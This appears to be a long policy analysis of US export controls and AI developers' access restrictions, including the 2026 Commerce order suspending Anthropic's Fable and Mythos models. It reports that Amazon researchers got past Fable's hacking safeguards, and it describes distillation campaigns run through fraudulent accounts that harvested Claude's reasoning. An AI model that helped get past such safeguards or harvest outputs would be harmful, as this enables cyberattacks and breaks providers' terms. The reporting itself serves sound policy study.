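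Trade diplomacy best explains why the Entity List proposal stalled. The panel had approved the names, so the administration had completed most of the work, but it reportedly waited because of concern about Beijing's reaction. The 2025 trade truce was still in force, and in mid-November 2026 Trump left for Asia expecting his third meeting of the year with Xi, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Asked why Commerce had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia scandal, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

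The disclosure proposal is further evidence of the same pressures. Reuters's sources described it as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. K3's weakness at hacking may have eased the pressure for a ban in July, but it cannot explain why officials still imposed none in the following months, even after Zhipu released a stronger model.

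### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model when they publish it. He argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

Once a model is published, copies are everywhere and there is no single point at which to block it. Developing one, however, takes enormous computing power, much of which still depends on American technology. Chan expected limits on remote access to chips to have a major effect on the pretraining of flagship models. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that without any overseas computing power, the company's major releases could come more than a year apart instead of about six months. Limits on that access can delay K3's successor but don't affect the copies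 of K3 already in use.

It would also affect some developers more than others. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on data centres abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on its chips. He thought it would become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware could sustain long training runs. If it can, Washington's current chokepoint will matter less for open-weight models too.

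A government could also intervene through the companies that host large models, since K3 is too big for most users to run themselves. The abandoned executive order on liability would have worked through these companies, as a domestic regulation rather than an export control. Users could still have moved to smaller Chinese models that run on a single machine.

China may restrict access to its largest models before the United States does. Shivam writes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Beijing proposed export controls on AI technologies in October, with several thresholds, including one of two trillion parameters. K3 is above that size. In Washington, the three bills Eastland described, which were bound for the defence package, covered only chips and chipmaking tools and left American companies free to download Chinese models.

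## Companies that cut off competitors

American companies can still download Chinese models, but the leading American developers refuse, through their contracts, to sell theirs in China. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who use its Claude models through Google's cloud forbid them to build a competing product with the service, or train a competing model on it, without approval. The terms also limit use to countries that Anthropic supports. Some contracts let the supplier cancel if the customer changes ownership.

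### Closing access from China

OpenAI had never officially offered its models in China, but developers there reached them through foreign addresses and resellers. In late June 2024 the company emailed some of those developers to say that from 9 July it would block requests from unsupported countries to its API, the interface through which software calls a model. Its brief statement named no event that had prompted the block. At the end of May OpenAI had reported closing accounts used by influence campaigns in China and elsewhere, and on 21 June the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Either could have contributed. Chinese models still trailed OpenAI's best at the time, so a rival's progress is unlikely to have prompted the block.

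After the block, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said its service to Chinese customers would not change. Within days, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu were offering developers who had lost access free use of their own models. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese ones, an effect that critics of chip controls also warn about.

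Anthropic already refused customers in China, but Chinese groups kept using Claude through subsidiaries registered in other countries. On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to any organisation whose owners control it from an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. A smaller stake could in principle be enough if it gives control. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to a *Financial Times* report that The Decoder cites.

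Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude to build products that end up serving the military. It said they could also distil Claude and then compete abroad with American companies. The announcement mentions no Chinese model. Anthropic seems to have acted to close a gap in its earlier rule, much as BIS did in October 2023 when it stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

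BIS adopted a similar ownership test less than four weeks later, extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that rule in November 2025 as part of the trade truce with Beijing, but Anthropic kept its own.

### When a rival buys the customer

Windsurf, an American start-up, made a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. The press reported in mid-April 2025 that OpenAI was in talks to buy the company, and in early May that the two had agreed on a price of about $3 billion. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners.

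OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and some of his staff, another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained, and Windsurf's users got Claude back. Windsurf's prospective owner had changed in those six weeks, while the product and its use of Claude had barely changed. The reported sale to OpenAI therefore explains the cutoff much better than a shortage of computing power does, though Anthropic's capacity may also have grown.

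Anthropic then withdrew OpenAI's own access to Claude in the days before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, saying that OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tools in violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry. Anthropic said it would still allow access for comparisons and safety tests, so the two companies disagreed mainly about where testing stops and product development starts.

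A year later OpenAI was the supplier. Cursor is a coding tool that lets users choose among models from several developers. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, announced it would buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. SpaceX wanted to own a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026), and said it was already training a model jointly with Cursor.

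SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor on 12 November and supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also mentioned its duty to control how customers used Astra, the strong new model it was about to release.

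The contract gave OpenAI a limited window to cancel after a change of control, so OpenAI could not have used that right when SpaceX announced the deal in June. The proposed shutoff date, 12 November, was exactly 90 days after the purchase closed. OpenAI did not publish the contract, but a 90-day window would explain both that date and the speed of the notice.

When OpenAI decided to end Cursor's access to its models, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. Musk wrote that he "couldn't care less", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) interprets the decision as a competitive move that strengthened Codex.

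Cursor's users could have kept using OpenAI's models by connecting their own paid accounts, which counts against a purely protective motive. Cursor would still have received the models' answers, so the cut-off would have done little to keep those answers out of software that SpaceX owned. It would have ended OpenAI's dealings with SpaceX and made OpenAI's models less convenient to choose.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November it extended access, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement. The tool, by then renamed Grok Build, got access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*, 2026). OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections for its models and their outputs, but neither side disclosed the financial terms (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned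 Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

OpenAI has not explained the reversal beyond crediting technical progress by the two teams. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI data-centre capacity, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Nothing confirms either guess. The notice gave OpenAI a bargaining position it had not had in June, and OpenAI got better terms.

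### Copying through false accounts

Distillation is one of the reasons given for both the ownership rule and the Cursor notice, and since early 2026 it has been American developers' main complaint against Chinese ones. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

The most detailed accusation came on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, which had alarmed Washington most, accounted for about 1 percent of the total.

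According to Anthropic, the developers worked through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. One network held more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data for reasoning models. It also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could serve as rewards in DeepSeek's own training.

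Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It said the request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the MiniMax traffic fitted that company's published product plans. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check this evidence. The advisory by American security agencies that September named the same three developers among others, which gives the accusation some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' own reports.

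How much the copying helped is harder to establish. Anthropic wrote that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models, but gave no measurement. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained its own smaller models on about 800,000 worked examples from R1, more than five times the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to it. Claude's answers alone are therefore unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. The 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax could explain more of that company's progress, and a developer may also have copied several American models.

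Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion because it supports export controls. It argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls fail, when copying explains part of that progress and large-scale copying requires advanced chips. The argument may be right, but supporters of the controls could use it to explain away almost any Chinese success.

Anthropic's accusations grew over the year. In late June it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Its September report on misuse described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi (93.5 The Lloyd). In October Anthropic said Zhipu had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. It also alleged that some questions Moonshot's customers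 asked Kimi had gone to Claude instead, including one linked to the Chinese army about analysing surveillance video (The Tribune, *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*).

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3. Zhipu did not immediately answer a request for comment on the October accusation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The dispute is partly about what counts as wrongdoing. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Musk's admission about xAI also shows that Chinese companies aren't the only ones to have used a competitor's outputs. The strongest part of the American case concerns false accounts and broken terms, which are violations even if distillation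 is legitimate.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99 percent. The measures mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which distillers value more than the answers. Anthropic limited the movement of that reasoning between accounts, added automatic filters, and began to cap or ban repeat offenders and charge for blocked requests.

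The estimate is loose, since a 90 percent cut leaves ten times as much copying as a 99 percent cut. It also rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations, which would presumably miss any campaign the company failed to detect. The company admits it does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Some legitimate developers had to rewrite their software because of the defences. Anthropic puts the rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1 percent, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million.

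### A company's reasons and a state's

Anthropic loses sales when it restricts access to Claude, unlike BIS, whose chip restrictions cost Nvidia sales. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the ownership rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars; its annualised revenue was then just over $5 billion. Anthropic also says it gave up trillions of tokens of paid traffic to fight distillation.

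Chen and Evers's claim that high-value businesses resist restrictions fits Nvidia better than Anthropic, partly because a chipmaker's customers seldom compete with it, while a developer's customers may use what they buy to build a replacement. In a hypothetical case, a coding company pays a developer $100 million a year, of which $40 million is profit. The coding company's new owner might train a rival model on the outputs, which would cost the developer $500 million. If the chance of this is one in ten, the expected loss is $50 million, more than the profit, and the developer does better to end the contract. If stricter terms and monitoring reduce the chance to one in twenty, the expected loss is $25 million and the developer does better to sell. OpenAI's change of mind over Cursor is consistent with this reasoning, although the actual figures are secret.

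The companies' choice of targets helps to separate commercial motives from security ones. Anthropic cut off Windsurf and OpenAI, which posed no foreign military risk, so it will restrict a competitor for commercial reasons alone. But its ownership rule also covers Chinese-owned shops and factories that will never build a model, and the reason to refuse those customers is concern about Chinese state control rather than commercial rivalry. A state's motives can also be mixed, but a government can present an advantage for its industry as a national interest, while a company that harms a competitor may have to defend itself in court.

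American courts generally let a business choose its customers, a principle the Supreme Court stated in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. The main exception is a monopolist that gives up a profitable arrangement to hurt a rival. The Court applied this exception in 1985 against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen and had stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then narrowed it in 2004. A plaintiff in Cursor's position would have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, which is difficult when other developers' models handle 95 percent of the traffic. European courts consider whether a rival can do without the product, and the same figure would weaken a claim there.

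Developers that agreed to refuse the same customer would face much more legal risk than a company acting alone, because the law treats a joint boycott by competitors more severely. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. Sharing this information leaves each company to decide about its own accounts. A common blacklist of Chinese developers would be harder for companies to defend, but a government can impose one without the legal risk of a joint boycott.

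### How quickly companies acted

| Restriction | Likeliest trigger | Lag | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blocks API traffic from China, July 2024 | Unstated | Unknown | Chinese developers recruited its users |
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf, June 2025 | Reported sale to OpenAI | About 7 weeks after first reports of talks, 4 after the reported agreement | Access returned in July under another owner |
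| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies, September 2025 | Use through foreign subsidiaries | Unknown; the practice was continuing | Accused developers used false accounts |
| OpenAI gives notice to Cursor, August 2026 | Change of ownership | 14 days after the purchase closed | New agreement after 96 days |
| Anthropic announces defences against distillation, October 2026 | Use of outputs to train competing models | Over 7 months after its first detailed accusation | Claimed cut of 90 to 99 percent |

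The seven-month lag makes Anthropic's response to distillation look slower than it was, because the company was closing accounts throughout and introduced its new defences gradually. A company can also observe a rival's distillation while it is under way. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic could therefore act before the rival's gain became public, whereas a government usually learns of a model when it is released.

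None of the five restrictions in the table closely followed a rival's breakthrough. The nearest case came earlier, on 4 December 2022, when Musk said he had paused OpenAI's access to Twitter's data for training, four days after the company released ChatGPT. He said he had only just learned of the arrangement and questioned OpenAI's governance and revenue plans. ChatGPT's success probably drew his attention to the contract. But he had owned Twitter for only five weeks and had been quarrelling with OpenAI's leaders for years, and either could help explain the pause.

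## The June 2026 licence order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and by that night the company had switched both off for everyone. Anthropic had cut off Windsurf and Chinese-owned companies by its own choice, but here it was responding to a government order. Officials were reacting to what an American model could do and who might get hold of it, as no rival had just released a strong model or chip.

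Both models belonged to a line called Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too good at hacking for general release. From April 2026 it gave an early version only to partners in Project Glasswing, who used it to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a newer model to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a request if it looks like part of a cyberattack.

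### Eighteen days

That week researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

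On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter signed by Commerce Secretary Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It took effect immediately because it was an is-informed letter. The models were offline by about 10 p.m.

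The letter's licence requirement did not apply to American users, but it did cover foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

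Commerce lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under the control. On 30 June he withdrew the control on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

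By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. An attacker can try again, so the content of the answers that get through matters more than the percentage. Anthropic says those answers lack the detail an attacker would need. According to 9to5Mac, the company also agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases.

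### What set off the letter

The company, the administration and the press have given different accounts:

| Point in dispute | Anthropic | The administration | Press reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Amazon found | A narrow bypass that exposed minor, already known flaws | A bypass that made a "cyber weapon" usable | An outside expert who read Amazon's findings thought the response excessive |
| Warning before the letter | 90 minutes, without details | Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | Hours of talks that day |
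| China's part | Officials never raised Chinese access in the talks | The letter named military intelligence users in China and Russia | Officials suspected a Glasswing partner of Chinese ties |

On the first point, both sides may be right, because they measured different things. Anthropic measured what the bypass exposed. It reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The expert, Katie Moussouris, agreed, though Anthropic had chosen her to read the findings. An administration official, however, compared the models themselves, telling Axios that no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. If Fable's safeguards ever failed completely, the public would have a hacking tool that only the best human experts could match. The question is whether a narrow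 bypass found in the first week is evidence that a general one exists. Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a general bypass, but that someone would probably find one eventually.

One weakness in the administration's case is that nobody has published a risk assessment from before the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the testers at CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Kessler also said that the letter needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which helps explain how it could go out a day after Jassy's call.

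The weakness in Fable does not fully explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5. That model already had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relied on choosing its users carefully. A control on Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of users. They may have listed both models only because they share an underlying model, but there is other evidence of distrust.

Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had shown the administration 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that it planned to add to Glasswing. The administration approved them, and Anthropic then disclosed about 50 more. Officials believed one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly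 Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concludes that Amazon's finding was the final trigger. It also notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, whose account makes Amazon's role look smaller.

The Korean case alone is a weak explanation for the order. *Wired* identified the company as SK Telecom, and Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* adds that it earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, though its parent group has large Chinese interests. SK Telecom denies any ties to China. Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access as soon as the White House asked, and officials did not threaten export controls then. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed source who said that suspected access by a China-linked group was part of the reason for the order.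 Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not mentioned this in the talks.

Politics is another possible reason for the order. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. David Sacks denied that the dispute played any part and said the administration acted reluctantly. The dispute may have left officials less willing to take Anthropic's word about the bypass. But if the administration had mainly wanted to punish the company, it would have had little reason to lift the control after 18 days or to ask OpenAI in June to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

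The evidence fits a decision in two stages. Mythos's hacking ability and the growing list of partners had made officials receptive to a control, and Amazon's report then determined when they imposed it. The order was anticipatory, because a Chinese gain through access to the American model was still only a fear. The 2022 letter to Nvidia was also anticipatory, and it too followed an American advance.

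### A control on using a model

Earlier controls covered chips, chipmaking tools and, in the unenforced rule of January 2025, model weights. The June letter covered the running model, so someone in Toronto who typed a question into Fable and read the reply would have received an export.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a clause in the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A Reuters report, published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), quotes an expert who said the Commerce Department had never used that power before. The second is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries,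 including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gave officials some basis for fearing that the models might reach such services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this ground.

It is harder to say whether using a model is an export at all. BIS opinions on remote access from 2009, 2011 and 2014 suggest that it is not, unless technology or source code is transferred. The remote access bill that the House passed in January 2026 also suggests this, because it would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such use.

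*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the models' weights, their dangerous answers, or access to them. Weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would mainly bar foreign employees from working with them, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could instead treat dangerous answers as controlled technology, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. That would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was the point in dispute. Controlling access itself has the least support in existing law.

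The government's best reply is that if competitors can rebuild much of a model from its answers, a process called distillation, then giving them access comes close to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by analogy with software. Export rules do not treat showing a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct some of the source code from it. The analogy is weaker if distillation is already happening on the scale that Anthropic itself alleged in February. Even then, officials could have limited heavy or suspicious use without barring every foreigner.

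On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the government's legal theory untested in court.

### The case for and against the order

Critics objected most to the lack of criteria. The chip rules and the January 2025 rule on model weights set numerical limits that a company could check in advance. The June letter named two products and gave no threshold, so other developers could not tell whether their next models would be covered. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to single companies. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it, then publish a control based on them.

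Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that rates a bypass by how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker can use it and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. A company has an interest in giving its own product's weaknesses low scores, so the scale would be more credible if the government or an independent body applied it.

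More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the control, arguing that it kept a useful tool from defenders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue more generally that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI. The control also contrasted awkwardly with chip policy, since BIS had spent the previous months approving chip sales to Chinese buyers and now stopped allied governments from using an American model.

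The order's defenders can argue that the stakes were high and the government had to act quickly. Even Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the order, says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. No such process existed, and a published rule would have taken months. If, as Sacks says, officials asked for a fix and Anthropic refused, the order would also look like a last resort.

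The control was also easy to reverse. A government that can easily lift a restriction loses little by imposing it first and studying the danger afterwards, which is roughly what Commerce did. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. But Commerce could not undo the effect on foreign customers, who had learned that Washington could shut off a service by letter within hours.

### Allies without access

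South Korean government agencies and companies had only just joined Glasswing when the order cut off their access, according to *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026). The Korean government kept working with Anthropic. On 17 June, while the models were still offline, the company opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the science ministry that named SK Telecom as a local partner.

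The G7 leaders met that week at Évian-les-Bains in France. At a round table with President Trump, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. Europeans disagreed about what the order meant for them. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order may have been a mistake but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts support him, since the order also shut out American customers and the dispute was with an American company.

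Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a state that relies on such models to defend its networks has to plan for losing them, whatever Washington's motive. They observe that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic hardware, keep open-weight models in reserve and pool resources within a region. They doubt that most states could train leading models themselves, because the cost grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power.

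The open-weight models that customers could fall back on would be largely Chinese. Moonshot released Kimi K3 two weeks after Fable returned, and a foreign hospital or bank that had lost Fable had a reason to consider it. If many switched, an order meant to keep American technology from China would have helped Chinese developers win customers. The control probably didn't last long enough to show whether many would switch.

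### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order seeking government review of AI models. The White House had called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

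The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The NSA's director would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners.

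The executive order says that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing, and Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accuses the administration of going beyond its own order ten days later. The letter is legally compatible with the order, which also leaves each department's existing powers intact, including export control. In practice, the letter changed what "voluntary" meant. Anthropic had already let the government test Fable before release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". In July, Kessler told Congress that BIS now had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" of companies that did not follow the voluntary path.

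OpenAI's behaviour supports that description. On 26 June, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, it launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. It called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Two weeks after seeing what had happened to a competitor, OpenAI was doing what the executive order described, although the agencies had not yet designed the scheme.

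Developers also kept setting their own limits, as OpenAI did with Astra in its dealings with Cursor. Neither kind of limit applied to open-weight models. By November anyone could download Zhipu's newest model without applying to Anthropic or the Commerce Department. An American developer had likened that model's ability to build complete attacks to that of Mythos Preview.

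## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Under a rule released on 16 November 2026 by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries access to large amounts of computing power. By controlling the chips instead of the rental service, BIS avoided the question of whether a foreigner's use of a service over a network counts as an export. The department had treated a foreigner's use of an American model as an export in a June order, but it withdrew the order before a court could examine that theory.

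### What needs a licence

The restricted companies are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the limit at 12 million TPP in total. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network as if they were one. The National Law Review reports that access through a middleman also counts, and Katten adds that the rule covers customers who train or supply models for restricted companies.

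A supplier has to find out who owns the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell it enough, the rule presumes that the supplier knew a licence was necessary, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

The rule also continues to apply to chips after they are sold. If an operator in Malaysia bought 2,000 H100s to serve local banks and later rented them all to a Chinese developer, it would need a licence even though the chips never left the building, because the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer. American export rules usually exempt foreign-made goods with only a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption does not apply here, so the rule still covers chips built into a foreign server.

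BIS will review applications case by case but has not said what it will weigh, so the rule could become a near-ban or a paperwork requirement. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Legal 500 lists as an open question what happens to an operator who applies in time and gets no answer.

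The rule exempts computing power that serves only "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, if the parties send BIS certain information. The exemption could spare some shopping and social media companies. It also leaves BIS relying on what the parties say about how the chips are used, since the same processors can train a language model.

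The data-centre control is aimed at renting, but a separate part of the rule is aimed mainly at smuggling. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to almost any buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly.

The rule also formally ended the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). To keep a model's weights from a foreign buyer, Commerce would now need a new rule or another letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

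### How much computing power the limit allows

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s or H200s, at about 16,000 TPP each. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That implies roughly 36,000 TPP each, about what a Blackwell chip delivers.

DeepSeek reported that the main training run of V3, the model on which it built R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so 750 of either would need about 3,700 hours, or five months, for the same work. DeepSeek took about two months with 2,048 chips. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough computing power in one place to repeat a 2024 training run slowly, but leading models of 2026 probably need many times more.

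It is less clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. Katten and the National Law Review describe access for "a company", while Morrison Foerster and Legal 500 refer to "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of ten Chinese customers, no customer exceeds the limit, but together they use 80 million TPP.

A developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators and stay below the limit at every one. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips must constantly exchange results between distant sites. Answering users' questions, or inference, is easier to divide because each conversation can run separately. The limit is therefore likely to affect training more than inference. This fits BIS's stated aim, reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026),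 of undermining restricted companies' ability to "train advanced SI models". SI, for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.

### A gap that officials had known about for years

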